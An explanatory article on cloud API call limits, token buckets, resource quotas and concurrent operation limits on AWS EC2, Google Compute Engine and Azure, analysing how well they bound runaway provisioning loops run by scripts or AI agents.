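# Cloud API throttling as a brake on automated provisioning loops

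## What a call limit is and how it differs from a resource quota

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out virtual machines. Customers start, inspect and delete them by sending requests, or calls, to the provider's application programming interface (API), often from a script. Throttling means refusing calls that arrive faster than an allowed rate, known as the call limit. A resource quota instead caps how many machines a customer may hold at once. The difference matters most for a provisioning loop, which is a script, tool or AI agent that creates cloud resources repeatedly without a person approving each one. A fault in such a loop repeats until something stops it, and every machine it starts costs money for as long as it runs.

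Call limits act on the control plane, the part of a cloud service that creates, changes, lists and deletes resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the rules for moving them. In a cloud service, a running machine belongs to the data plane, but launching it is a control-plane action. On EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, a single launch call makes the control plane find a physical host with room, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. A call that only reads a machine's state is also a control-plane call. Throttling control-plane calls doesn't affect existing machines, which keep running and adding to the bill.

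A script meant to start one machine sends a launch call and gets back an identifier. It then sends a describe call, which reads the machine's state, and exits if the machine exists. If the describe call finds no such machine, the script treats the launch as failed and starts again.

The exit test is wrong because the result of one EC2 call can take a while to become visible to the next. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* gives the example of a describe call sent right after a successful launch, which may return a "not found" error for a machine that exists. AWS advises repeating the describe call, with waits that grow from a couple of seconds to a few minutes. A script that always checks too early leaves a machine running on each pass and orders another. AWS also lets customers make a launch call idempotent, so that sending it twice yields one machine, but that doesn't help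 here because the script treats each launch as a new request.

### Three limits the script can meet

Google Cloud divides its limits into three types and calls them all quotas. In the table, "resource quota" means only the type Google calls an allocation quota.

| Limit | What it counts | What clears a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Resource quota | Machines, or processors, that exist | Deleting some, or getting a larger quota |
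| Call limit | Calls arriving in a period of time | Waiting |
| Concurrent operation limit | Accepted operations not yet finished | Waiting until some finish |

In Google's example of a resource quota, a project is allowed 100 machines of some type, already has 99, and requests ten more. The request fails, and will keep failing until someone deletes nine machines or Google raises the quota. On EC2, even deleting machines may not help immediately, because terminated machines still count toward the limit for a while. A call limit requires no such action because the allowance of calls renews automatically.

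The concurrent operation limit falls between a call limit and a resource quota. It clears as running operations finish, but some Google operations that create machines can take as long as an hour. A script that sends launches without waiting for earlier ones to finish may reach this limit early, while one that waits for each launch has only one unfinished operation at a time and will rarely reach it.

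Error messages do not always distinguish between call limits, concurrent operation limits and resource quotas. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas*, a project with too many unfinished operations gets the message "Rate Limit Exceeded"; the code that identifies the real cause is deeper in the API response, and Google's log viewer does not show it. EC2 returns RequestLimitExceeded for too many calls and InstanceLimitExceeded for too many machines. Code that matches only "LimitExceeded" will respond to an exceeded resource quota by waiting, which does not clear it.

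### The token bucket

AWS enforces its EC2 call limits with a token bucket, and Microsoft is moving Azure customers to the same method. The bucket is a counter with two settings: the bucket size B, which is the most tokens it can hold, and the refill rate r, the number of tokens that return each second. It works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with B tokens.
2. Each call that arrives takes one token, and the provider carries it out.
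3. Tokens return at rate r. Any that would overfill the bucket are lost.
4. A call that finds the bucket empty gets an error.

A limiter can do this without a running clock. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes a version that stores each user's token count and last refill time, then calculates the tokens due whenever a call comes in. A refused call takes no token in this version, so a loop that keeps calling when the bucket is empty still gets r calls accepted every second.

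The method comes from computer networking, where a router can also hold a packet when the bucket is empty and send it later. Cloud providers return an error instead, so any waiting happens in the customer's software.

A bound on the number of accepted calls follows from counting tokens. Let N(t) be the number of calls accepted in a stretch of t seconds. At the start of the stretch the bucket holds at most B tokens. During it, at most r × t more arrive. Every accepted call uses up one token, and nobody can spend tokens that were never there, so

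N(t) ≤ B + r × t

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, proves the same bound by tracking the number of tokens in the bucket. As long as no token overflows, the tokens in the bucket plus the calls accepted so far, minus r × t, always equal B, because each accepted call uses one token and the r × t term cancels the refills. The number of tokens cannot fall below zero, so the number of accepted calls cannot exceed B + r × t. Overflow discards tokens, which only lowers the number of calls that can be accepted. The bound applies to a stretch beginning at any moment, so a customer who has been idle for a week has saved up only B calls.

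AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives the example of a bucket that holds B = 100 tokens and refills at r = 20 tokens a second, the settings for a call that only reads data. Launch calls have much smaller buckets. A customer can make 100 calls at once and then 20 a second indefinitely. If they stop, an empty bucket refills in five seconds. These settings allow at most 100 + 20 × 60 = 1,300 calls in a minute, 72,100 in an hour and 1,728,100 in a day. The initial burst is about 8% of the minute's total but a negligible part of the day's, so over long periods the total depends almost entirely on r. AWS adds tokens once a second rather than continuously, which can shift these totals by at most one refill, or 20 calls.

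Suppose a faulty loop attempts 50 calls a second against this bucket. In the first second, all 50 succeed, leaving 50 tokens, and the refill raises that to 70. In the next second, another 50 succeed, leaving 20 tokens, and the refill raises that to 40. In the third second, 40 calls succeed and the API refuses the other 10. From the fourth second on, 20 calls succeed each second and 30 fail. The API never refuses calls from a loop that attempts fewer than 20 a second.

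### Fixed windows

A simpler limiter counts calls in fixed periods, such as one minute, and resets the count to zero at the start of each period. A limit of 1,200 calls a minute has the same long-run average as a refill rate of 20 a second, but it allows much larger bursts. A customer can send 1,200 calls in the last second of one minute and 1,200 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket above would accept at most 140 calls in those two seconds. Over an hour the difference is small, with at most 73,200 calls under the fixed-period limit and 72,100 under the token bucket.

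Google's daily call quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time, so a project with a quota of 1,000 calls a day can make 2,000 within a few minutes of midnight. Its per-minute quotas reset one minute after the first request. Google calls this a "rolling window", but its description is closer to what *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the manual for the Python library `limits`, calls a fixed window, which opens when the first call arrives. If that reading is right, a customer with a quota of 1,200 calls a minute can still make almost twice that many in a few moments, by sending one call to open the window, 1,199 just before it closes, and another 1,200 just after.

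A true rolling window removes the problem by storing the time of every accepted call and counting those from the past minute, but this takes more memory. Guan puts it at 800 megabytes for a million users with a limit of 100 calls each, compared with 16 megabytes for token buckets.

### Why providers throttle

Providers say they limit calls mainly to protect the shared service. AWS throttles EC2 calls for each account in each region to help the service's performance and ensure fair usage among customers. Google Cloud cites fairness and preventing overload. Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests* gives "an optimal experience" for virtual machine users as the aim of its compute limits. These reasons fit launch calls because the work they trigger uses shared machinery, which one customer's runaway script can tie up.

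With one exception, these reasons do not include controlling the customer's spending. The exception is AWS's *Managing and monitoring API throttling in your workloads*, an undated blog post that lists two purposes for API rate limits, one of which is to protect customers from malicious code or misconfigurations that lead to "unexpected charges". By contrast, AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* describes resource caps as a guard against accidentally provisioning too much, and request rate limits as a way to protect services from abuse.

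The blog post is right in a narrow sense, because a loop that starts machines more slowly also runs up charges more slowly. But a token represents a call or, for some EC2 actions, a machine, not an amount of money, so launching a machine uses the same number of tokens whatever its price. Guan also lists cost control among the general uses of rate limiting, with paid third-party APIs as an example. Where each call has a price, a limit on calls per hour also limits spending per hour. With virtual machines, the cost comes from what keeps running after the call, which a call limit does not control.

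### Speed limit and stop

"Brake" can mean two things here. A speed limit bounds the rate at which a loop creates machines. A stop ends the loop.

A token bucket with a positive refill rate limits how fast a loop can make calls, but not how many it can make in total. If the bucket starts with B tokens and refills at r tokens per second, a loop that spends each token as it arrives reaches any larger total of M accepted calls after (M − B) / r seconds. With B = 100 and r = 20, a million calls take just under 14 hours. Cutting r to a tenth makes it almost six days. Only r = 0 would cap the total, because the bucket would then be a single allowance of B calls that never refilled.

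A call limit also doesn't slow a loop that already runs below it. If the script with the wrong exit test takes 30 seconds per pass and makes two calls each time, it stays far below a refill rate of 20 a second and starts 2,880 machines in a day without a single refused call.

The concurrent operation limit also limits speed. If at most C operations may be unfinished and each takes d seconds, then each of the C slots can take a new operation every d seconds, and the number accepted in t seconds is at most C + (C / d) × t. This is the same bound as the token bucket's, with C as the bucket size and C / d as the refill rate. With ten slots and launches that take 40 seconds, a loop can launch 15 machines a minute indefinitely.

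A resource quota limits how many resources a script can hold at once, however long it runs. A quota of 100 machines stops the script from growing past 100, but it doesn't necessarily stop the loop, because the script may keep sending launch calls and receiving errors. If the script also deletes machines, it frees room under the quota and can launch any number in total, as long as it never has more than 100 at a time.

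A call limit can still stop a script if its author wrote it to treat the first refusal as a fatal error and exit. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for telling clients how much of their allowance is left, warns server operators that throttling does not prevent clients from issuing requests. Many clients keep issuing them because the libraries AWS supplies for calling its services retry automatically.

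## Amazon EC2's limits on launching and describing machines

EC2's call limits apply to a whole account in one Region (a geographic area with its own data centers), so they cover every call the account makes there, whether from a script, a command-line tool or AWS's web console. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors*, an older help page, individual users' calls also count against their account's limits. An AI agent therefore doesn't get a separate allowance by having its own user name. If it uses up the launch calls in a Region, other people's launch calls from the same account fail there too. An agent that works in two Regions has two sets of limits and can launch twice as fast.

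Within a Region, each type of call has its own allowance, so a script that has used up one allowance can still make other types of call. The RunInstances call launches new virtual machines, which AWS calls instances.

### Two buckets for every launch

EC2 limits RunInstances calls with two token buckets. Each call takes one token from the request bucket, which holds 5 tokens and refills at 2 per second. It also takes one token for each machine it requests from a second bucket, which holds 1,000 tokens and refills at the same rate. AWS calls this second limit "resource rate limiting". It differs from a resource quota because its tokens refill over time.

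If both buckets are full and the account's resource quota has room, EC2 immediately accepts a single call for 1,000 machines, which takes one token from the request bucket and all 1,000 from the machine bucket. The four remaining request tokens cannot launch anything until machine tokens return. Another call for 1,000 machines has to wait 500 seconds, and any smaller launch in the meantime makes the wait longer.

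Suppose a script sends 1,000 calls at once, each for one machine. The first five succeed, and EC2 refuses the other 995 because the request bucket is empty, even though the machine bucket still holds 995 tokens. If the script keeps resending the refused calls, two succeed each second, and the last of the 1,000 machines starts after 995 / 2 = 497.5 seconds. The machine bucket never runs short, because it gains two tokens a second and loses two.

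For a loop that asks for k machines in every call, the bound from the previous section applies once to each bucket. If M(t) is the number of machines launched in t seconds, then

M(t) ≤ k × (5 + 2t) and M(t) ≤ 1,000 + 2t

When each call asks for one machine (k = 1), the request bucket is always the tighter limit. With k = 10, the loop launches 50 machines at once and then 20 a second for about 53 seconds, until the machine bucket is empty and the rate drops to 2 a second. With k = 200, five calls empty both buckets. Batching therefore changes how many machines a loop gets at the start, but the rate settles to 2 a second in every case.

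AWS does not say whether a call fails or starts as many machines as the tokens allow when it requests more machines than the machine bucket has tokens for. AWS does write that EC2 limits a call when a bucket has not refilled enough "to support the next API request", which suggests that the whole call fails.

### Limits on other EC2 calls

These are the default limits for the calls that matter most to a provisioning loop. AWS describes calls that create, change or delete something as "mutating".

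| Call | Request bucket size | Request refill per second | Machine bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| RunInstances (launch new machines) | 5 | 2 | 1,000, refill 2 |
| StartInstances (restart stopped machines) | 5 | 2 | 1,000, refill 2 |
| Ordinary mutating calls | 50 | 5 | None listed |
| Describe calls | 100 | 20 | None |
| Certain describe calls without filter or pagination | 50 | 10 | None |

StartInstances has its own pair of buckets, so launching new machines does not use up the allowance for restarting old ones.

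These limits don't appear to depend on price. AllocateHosts, which rents a whole physical server, is an ordinary mutating call, so a loop can make 50 calls in a burst and 5 a second afterwards. PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering, which commits the customer to pay for one or three years, has a bucket of 5 that refills at 5 a second. A loop that launches EC2's cheapest machine one at a time gets only 2 calls a second.

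Like RunInstances, RequestSpotInstances launches machines, but it uses spare capacity sold at a discount. Its request bucket holds 50 tokens and refills at 5 a second. AWS puts the call in a "resource-intensive" category that is supposed to have lower limits than ordinary mutating calls, but its table gives the same figures for both. The table lists no separate bucket for the number of machines the call launches.

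### Why reading is cheaper than launching

The allowance for describe calls refills ten times as fast as the one for launch calls. According to AWS's older help page, describe calls "simply retrieve cached data", while calls that create or modify resources get a lower limit. The lower limit fits the extra work a launch sets off.

Seven calls, including those that list machines, disks and network interfaces, use the smaller describe bucket when the caller neither filters the results nor fetches them a page at a time (pagination). AWS recommends doing both but does not explain the lower limit. The limit is probably lower because listing machines without filtering or pagination returns every machine the account has in the Region. The work done per token therefore grows with the number of machines, which a runaway loop increases on every pass.

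A loop that makes one describe call per launch will reach the launch limit first. At 2 launches a second, it can make up to ten describe calls per launch, or five without a filter or pagination, without exceeding the describe limit. Some scripts make more, such as one that checks each new machine every five seconds for a minute. At that launch rate, its 12 checks per machine add up to 24 a second, which is over the limit of 20.

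EC2 then rejects some of the describe calls while the launches still go through. If the faulty script in the previous section treats any failed describe call as a failed launch, it requests another machine after each rejection. The describe limit then causes extra launches, though the launch limit still restricts their rate.

Most describe calls from AWS's web console draw on a separate bucket, which holds 100 tokens and refills at 10 a second. So a person can usually still use the console to look up what a loop has created after the loop has used up the account's allowance for other describe calls.

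### The RequestLimitExceeded error

EC2 returns RequestLimitExceeded when either the request bucket or the machine bucket has too few tokens for a launch, so the code alone does not identify the bucket. AWS says that the error in a launch script usually means either request or resource rate limiting. Making fewer, larger calls helps when the request bucket is empty but not when the machine bucket is.

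AWS sometimes returns the same code when it throttles calls because of an operational problem of its own, according to its *Monitor Amazon EC2 API requests using Amazon CloudWatch*. The error message then mentions the problem, and the throttling ends once AWS has fixed it. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can count these refusals separately from ordinary ones and raise an alarm, but only for customers who have asked AWS support to switch on the EC2 call metrics. Even then, a loop that stays under the limits produces no refusals to count.

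Programs often decide how to handle an error from its HTTP status, the number sent with every web response. RequestLimitExceeded has status 503, according to *Monitoring Amazon EC2 API Usage* in the manual for Karpenter, a tool that adds machines to clusters. A 503 normally means that a server is temporarily unavailable. AWS advises customers to retry after server errors (5xx) and to correct the request after client errors (4xx). Code that follows this advice will retry an EC2 launch refused with RequestLimitExceeded.

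The rule fails for AWS's container service, ECS. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API*, ECS reports throttling as a ThrottlingException with status 400, a client error. A script that checks only the status code would stop, although waiting and retrying would have worked.

### Whether refused calls use up tokens

AWS does not document whether a refused request removes a token from the request bucket. It writes that "each request that you make removes one token", which may or may not include refused requests.

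Whether throttling could ever shut a loop out completely depends partly on whether EC2 counts refused calls against future refills of the request allowance. If it doesn't, a script that sends 50 launch calls a second still gets two machines a second. If it did, the script would use up refills faster than they arrived, and no launch would succeed until the script slowed down.

AWS's example fits the first reading better. When a customer makes more than 100 describe calls of one type in a second, "the remaining requests within that second fail", and AWS mentions no later penalty. The first reading also matches the token bucket in the previous section, where a refused call removes no tokens.

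A launch call needs tokens from two buckets, and one may have enough when the other does not. AWS does not describe the order in which EC2 checks the buckets, or whether it returns tokens after refusing a call. This matters for a script that has just launched 1,000 machines and keeps requesting 1,000 more. If its refused calls use only request tokens, the machine bucket refills and the script gets another 1,000 machines about every 500 seconds. If they also use up whatever machine tokens have accumulated, the bucket never fills and the script gets no more machines. A customer who wants the limit to act as a brake should assume that refused calls use no machine tokens and that the loop keeps launching at the full refill rate.

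### Fleets and Auto Scaling groups

Customers can also leave the launching to AWS by calling CreateFleet with a target capacity and the acceptable machine types and locations. The "instant" fleet is the type most like a RunInstances call. AWS's *Configure an EC2 Fleet of type instant* explains that AWS makes one attempt to launch the whole target, then returns a list of the machines that started and the errors for those that did not.

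AWS's *Quotas for EC2 Fleet and Spot Fleet* lists a maximum target capacity of 10,000 units for one fleet and 100,000 across all fleets in a Region, with no limit on the number of instant fleets. A unit is not always one machine. In one of AWS's examples, a target of 40 units could mean 40 smaller machines or 5 larger ones.

The limit on CreateFleet calls is unclear. AWS's table of limits does not name CreateFleet, so by AWS's general rule it should be an ordinary mutating call, with a bucket of 50 and a refill rate of 5 a second. But *Rate limits and scale*, by RunsOn, which makes a tool that starts EC2 machines for GitHub build jobs, gives the usual default as 2 a second, the same as for RunInstances. RunsOn may be using the limits that AWS actually applies to accounts, which can differ from the table.

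It is unclear whether machines launched by CreateFleet take tokens from the RunInstances machine bucket. AWS lists machine buckets only for RunInstances, StartInstances, StopInstances and TerminateInstances. Read literally, this means one CreateFleet call could launch up to 10,000 machines at once if the resource quota allowed it. But EC2 may carry out fleet launches through RunInstances. Karpenter's manual lists both calls among those Karpenter uses to launch machines, but does not cover how EC2 counts them.

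About four years ago, a customer who wanted to start 2,000 machines with a single fleet request asked on AWS's public forum, in *ec2 throttling and batch operations*, whether EC2 would start only 1,000 and make the rest wait for the bucket to refill. The question has no public answer, and AWS's documentation doesn't settle it.

An Auto Scaling group is a set of machines that AWS keeps at a size the customer chooses. Calls to change that size go to a separate service, EC2 Auto Scaling. All calls to that service share one limit of their own, according to AWS's *How do I keep my Auto Scaling API calls from being throttled?*. A customer can therefore raise a group from 10 machines to 500 with a single call, without calling RunInstances. AWS then launches the machines through instant fleets.

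According to AWS's monitoring guide, calls that AWS services make on a customer's behalf do not count toward the customer's API throttling limits, but calls by outside companies' tools do. This exemption presumably also covers the machine bucket, because AWS describes both request and resource rate limiting as types of API throttling, but the guide mentions only requests, not machines. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a fleet that the customer creates directly, because that depends on whether EC2 treats the launches inside the fleet as AWS's calls or the customer's.

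AWS applies its usual EC2 resource quotas to machines in a fleet. In *Auto Scaling Fails Due to EC2 InstanceLimitExceeded*, another forum question, an AWS employee explains that Auto Scaling "is just asking EC2 to launch instances for you" and that all the normal EC2 quotas apply. A loop that switches from RunInstances to fleets or Auto Scaling groups may avoid the machine bucket, but it still cannot hold more machines than its resource quota allows.

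### Container launches on Fargate

Other AWS services have quite different limits. Fargate runs containers (packaged programs) without the customer having to manage the underlying machines. Customers launch them as "tasks" through ECS or as "pods" through EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service. An account can launch 100 tasks and pods in a burst in a Region, then 20 a second. The burst is a tenth the size of the one EC2's machine bucket allows, but the steady rate is ten times as high.

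A loop that runs long enough can start more containers than machines. With full buckets and large batches, the EC2 loop can launch 1,000 machines immediately, while the Fargate loop needs (1,000 − 100) / 20 = 45 seconds to launch 1,000 tasks. Both reach 1,100 after 50 seconds, and the Fargate loop is ahead from then on. AWS warns that actual launch rates also depend on other factors, such as how long container images take to download.

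Fargate also limits RunTask, the ECS call that launches tasks, to 20 calls a second. Each call can start up to ten tasks, so ten calls can use the whole burst of 100. A loop that requests one task at a time loses little, because although it can start only 20 tasks in the first second rather than 100, it can then sustain the full rate of 20 a second. By contrast, a loop that launches EC2 machines one at a time can launch only 5 in a burst instead of 1,000.

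RunTask calls are also limited by ECS itself, which groups calls into categories that share a bucket. RunTask's category has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 40 per second. StopTask is in the same category, so a loop that starts tasks uses up some of the allowance for stopping them.

### Getting higher limits

EC2's published call limits are defaults, and AWS may raise them for a customer who asks. The customer opens a support case for a particular account and Region and names each call that needs a higher limit. For RunInstances, the customer must also say whether to raise the request limit or the machine limit. AWS asks for a short description of the use, the identifiers of some refused calls if available, and the hour when throttling or usage peaked.

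AWS advises customers to ask for at most three times the existing limit in a single request. For RunInstances, that would raise the refill rate from 2 to 6 calls a second. The request bucket holds only 5 tokens, so the customer should ask for a bigger one at the same time. AWS publishes no ceiling, and its advice covers only a single request, so a customer could ask again later and go from 6 to 18. RunsOn suggests a rate of 10 for the second-largest setting of its software and 20 for the largest. A customer who starts from 2 and follows AWS's advice would need two requests to reach 10 and three to reach 20.

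AWS also recommends raising refill rates before bucket sizes. This makes sense for a business that launches machines all day, but it weakens the limit as a brake because it lets a loop run faster over the long term. The increase applies to the whole account in that Region, so it raises the limit for a faulty script as well as for the workload that needed it.

An account's limits may be well above the published ones. Karpenter's manual tells customers to look up the values that apply to them in Service Quotas, AWS's tool for viewing and changing limits. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Service Limits Explorer*, an independent catalog, lists 1,782 EC2 entries from Service Quotas, including bucket sizes and refill rates, and marks 230 as adjustable.

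Customers can also get more calls by using more accounts, without asking for an increase. AWS recommends spreading workloads over several accounts, partly because each has its own call limits in each Region. If a loop uses up the launch calls in one account, the other accounts keep theirs. But a loop with permission to launch machines in five accounts has five pairs of launch buckets in every Region it can use.

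## Google Cloud's and Azure's limits on management calls

Google Cloud divides a customer's resources into projects, much as AWS divides them into accounts, and gives each project its own call limits. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, which covers its service for renting virtual machines, calls them rate quotas or API quotas. Calls from the web console, Google's command-line tool and software identities all count toward the same quotas, so an AI agent with its own identity still shares its allowance with everyone else in the project, as on EC2.

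Google sorts Compute Engine's calls into groups, each with its own quota per minute. Using up one group's quota doesn't reduce the others, so a loop that has run out of launch calls can still read the state of its machines. Calls that act on machines also have a separate quota in each region, so a loop that can launch machines in three regions has three quotas to draw on. Google Cloud's *Migrate API quotas from global metrics to regional metrics* describes the change from the earlier project-wide quotas.

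### Quotas that reset each minute

A per-minute quota resets all at once, unlike a token bucket, which refills gradually. In Google's example, a project that uses up a quota at 10:00:15 gets it back at 10:01:00, when the next interval starts, so Compute Engine's intervals seem to follow the clock. According to Google's general description of per-minute quotas, however, the minute starts with the first request.

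Unused calls do not carry over from one minute to the next, so a project can burst to at most two full quotas of calls, one just before a reset and one just after. A loop that calls as fast as it can will launch machines for the first few seconds of each minute and be refused for the rest.

Google has also merged many older quotas into a few larger ones. Google Cloud's *Use simplified API quota metrics in Cloud Monitoring* lists ten older counts of regional writes, for actions as different as moving an IP address and taking a disk snapshot. A single quota for writes per region replaces all ten. A loop that launches a machine and takes a snapshot on each pass used to count against two quotas and now counts against one. Google says the merged quotas have higher limits, so a loop that only launches machines can probably make more calls before reaching the limit. Customers with alarms on the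 older counts need to switch them to the new ones.

Google's list of quotas gives no default for regional writes, but customers can look up their project's value and request an increase in the Google Cloud console. Google also limits total reads and writes in a region. Customers cannot raise this limit, so it caps how fast a project's loops can make calls there, even after a quota increase.

One of Google's older quotas could almost have stopped a loop outright. It let a project register software licenses 150 times a minute but only 30 times a day, so a loop running at full speed would have used up the day's allowance in 12 seconds. Google has since merged this quota into the general one for writes that don't belong to a region, and it is unclear whether the daily cap still applies. Google lists no daily quota for launching machines.

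### What a launch costs

On Compute Engine, some calls use up more of a quota than others. Google Cloud charges each call according to how complex it is to serve, and publishes the cost of each. These are some of the costs that count toward the regional write quota:

| Call | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Launch one machine (`instances.insert`) | 6 |
| Launch many machines (`instances.bulkInsert`) | 6 |
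| Buy a commitment (`regionCommitments.insert`) | 3 |
| Restart a stopped machine (`instances.start`) | 2 |
| Change the size of a managed group of machines (`instanceGroupManagers.resize`) | 1 |
| Stop or delete a machine (`instances.stop`, `instances.delete`) | 1 |

With a quota of W units a minute, a loop that launches machines one at a time can launch W / 6 machines a minute. If W were 1,200, a figure chosen only for illustration, the loop could launch 200 machines a minute, or 3.3 a second. The same quota would allow 600 restarts or 1,200 deletions a minute.

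The number of units a call uses depends on the type of call, not the machine. Launching the cheapest machine uses six units, the same as launching one with several expensive graphics processors. Creating a commitment, which binds the customer to pay for resources over a long period, uses only three.

Bulk insert is the most important case for a provisioning loop. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine API . regionInstances* explains that the call creates multiple machines in a region, with the number set by a parameter called count. Each call uses six units of quota whatever the count, so a loop that asks for k machines per call can launch k × W / 6 machines a minute. With a write quota of W = 1,200 units a minute and k = 100, that is 20,000 machines a minute. EC2's second bucket limits large batches by number of machines, but Google's write quota has no equivalent. A maximum count per call, if there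 is one, would limit k but not the number of calls.

The resource quota is likely to stop such a loop before a call limit does. *We're stuck at 5k cores even after having our quota increased* (Lind, 2024) describes a computing cluster that could not grow past 166 machines. Each machine had 30 discounted, reclaimable processor cores, for a total of 4,980, and the project's quota for such cores was 5,000. Another machine would have raised the total to 5,010, so Google refused the cluster's bulk insert call.

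Managed instance groups are Google's counterpart to AWS's Auto Scaling groups. Raising a group from 10 machines to 500 uses one unit of quota, compared with six for launching a single machine directly. Google's table does not show whether the launches that follow the resize call also use the project's write quota. If they don't, a loop that resizes groups faces almost no call limit.

Google also limits some reads according to how much a project holds. When a project lists its machines with a filter that discards more than 10,000 resources, the request uses one extra quota unit for every 10,000 discarded. A project may use 75 of these units a minute in each region, and it cannot get more. A script that looks for its newest machine among 20,000 others would use two units per search, so it could search 37 times a minute. AWS does roughly the opposite, setting a lower limit on lists that have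 neither a filter nor pagination. Google's rule affects only projects that are already very large, so it does not slow a loop's first 10,000 machines.

### The limit on unfinished operations

Google Cloud accepts a call to launch a machine before the machine is ready, and the work continues as an operation. Its concurrent operation limit caps how many operations can be unfinished at once, and it applies to every call that creates, changes or deletes a Compute Engine resource. The default for most types of operation is 500 per project in each region. Another limit applies to the total across all types.

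A limit of C unfinished operations that take d seconds each allows an average of C / d new operations a second. With C = 500 and d = 30, that is about 16.7 a second, or 1,000 a minute. If each operation took an hour, the limit would allow 500 an hour.

Launches, deletions and disk creation have separate default limits. Google does not list the launch default beside the 500. Customers can see the values for their project in the console or with Google's command-line tool.

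A loop that launches machines one at a time has to stay within both the write quota and the concurrent operation limit:

launches per second ≤ the smaller of W / 360 and C / d

(The 360 is six units per launch times 60 seconds.) With W = 1,200, if C were also 500 for launches, the write quota would be the tighter limit for launches that take less than 150 seconds, and the concurrent operation limit would be tighter for slower ones.

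The concurrent operation limit slows the loop when Google's systems are busy. If launches take twice as long, C / d halves without anyone changing a setting, whereas the write quota allows the same number of calls however busy the systems are. The automatic slowdown helps a provider protect shared machinery, but it is less useful as a brake on spending, because the loop runs fastest when the systems are working well.

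It is unclear whether a bulk insert of 100 machines counts as one unfinished operation or 100. If it counts as one, the limit on unfinished operations restricts batches very little.

Customers can ask for a larger write quota, but they cannot change the concurrent operation limit. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Compute Engine concurrent operations quota* describes it as a system limit and recommends running fewer operations at the same time. Because it is fixed, it limits provisioning speed more dependably than a quota that someone else on the team may have had raised for a different job.

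### Google's 403 errors

A Compute Engine call that exceeds a rate quota fails with HTTP status 403 and the reason rateLimitExceeded. Google advises waiting a minute and trying again. Status 403 usually means the caller lacks permission, so a script that checks only the status may mistake an exceeded quota for a permission problem and give up.

According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot quota errors*, Google services other than Compute Engine answer an ordinary web request that exceeds a quota with status 429 ("too many requests"). Compute Engine typically returns 403 for both rate and resource quotas, and only the accompanying code differs, with RATE_LIMIT_EXCEEDED for a rate quota and QUOTA_EXCEEDED for a resource quota. Lind's cluster also received a 403, and waiting a minute would not have cleared it.

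Exceeding the concurrent operation limit also produces a 403 with the reason rateLimitExceeded. Google's log viewer omits the code that identifies this cause, CONCURRENT_OPERATIONS_QUOTA_EXCEEDED, but shows which method failed and where. A customer can use these details to find the matching limit in the console and check whether usage was near that limit when the errors occurred.

### Azure's two layers of limits

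Azure groups resources into subscriptions. Every management call goes first to a common entrance called Azure Resource Manager, which passes it on to a resource provider, the service responsible for that kind of resource. The compute provider handles virtual machines, and the network provider handles the network interfaces that connect them. Both layers have limits, so a call to create a machine goes through these steps:

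1. Resource Manager looks up the bucket for the caller's subscription, region, identity and type of operation. If the bucket is empty, it refuses the call.
2. It also checks a larger limit that covers every caller in the subscription.
3. If the call passes both checks, Resource Manager forwards it to the compute provider.
4. The compute provider applies its own limits and may still refuse the call.

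In the first step, the bucket for writes, which include creating and changing resources, holds 200 tokens and refills at 10 per second. Deletions have a separate bucket with the same size and refill rate, and reads have one that holds 250 tokens and refills at 25 per second. One caller can therefore make at most 200 + 10 × 3,600 = 36,200 writes in an hour. Microsoft says the limits may be lower for free and trial customers.

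Unlike EC2 and Compute Engine, Azure gives each principal, Microsoft's term for the user or application making a call, its own bucket. If an AI agent with its own identity uses up its writes on Azure, other principals can usually keep working, whereas on the other two clouds their calls would be refused too.

The drawback is that adding identities raises the number of calls allowed. The limit for the whole subscription is 15 times the limit for one principal, or 3,000 writes in a burst and 150 a second afterward. A company that runs 15 agents under 15 identities can use that entire limit. If the agents shared one identity, they would get 10 writes a second in total.

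According to Microsoft, Resource Manager counts calls by the caller's region, while a provider counts them by the resource's region. A script running in one region that creates machines in five would therefore draw on one Resource Manager bucket but five sets of provider limits. Microsoft wrote this about its older system, and the new one may count regions differently.

### When the network provider is the tighter limit

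Azure's network provider accepts 1,000 writes and deletions every five minutes, an average of 3.3 a second. This limit can slow a loop more than Resource Manager does, because every virtual machine needs a network interface.

Suppose a script creates each machine with two writes, one for the network interface and one for the machine. Resource Manager's steady rate of 10 writes a second would allow five machines a second. But the network provider allows 3.3 interfaces a second, so over time the script can create only 3.3 machines a second.

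The network limit has no effect for the first three minutes. If the script starts with a full bucket, Resource Manager lets it create 100 machines at once and then five a second. After 180 seconds it has created 100 + 5 × 180 = 1,000 machines and used up its 1,000 network writes. If the five-minute periods are fixed and one began when the script did, the script must then wait 120 seconds. Its Resource Manager bucket refills during the wait, so the script can repeat the cycle and create 1,000 more machines every five minutes.

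A script that also creates a public IP address for each machine makes three writes per machine, two of them to the network provider. The network provider's limit then allows 1.7 machines a second, and Resource Manager's limit allows 3.3.

Extra identities may not help against the network limit. Microsoft writes that a provider's limits apply within each subscription, for the region of the resource, which suggests that all callers share them. But elsewhere on the same page, it writes that provider limits also apply per user. A loop with 15 identities would still get 3.3 machines a second if all callers share the limit, but could get 50 if each identity has its own.

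Azure's storage provider allows 10 writes a second for managing storage accounts, the same as Resource Manager's steady rate for one caller, but only 1,200 an hour. A loop that created a storage account with every machine would make three writes per machine, so Resource Manager would limit it to about 3.3 machines a second. At that rate, the loop would use up the hour's storage allowance in about six minutes, averaging one machine every three seconds over the full hour.

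### How the limits have grown

Before 2024, Resource Manager allowed each principal 1,200 writes an hour. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2024) announced the move to token buckets in March of that year and said that it raised the limits to about 30 times their previous level for writes, 7.5 times for reads and 2.4 times for deletions. These multiples compare steady rates, excluding bursts. The new steady rate of ten writes a second is 36,000 an hour, or 30 times the old limit.

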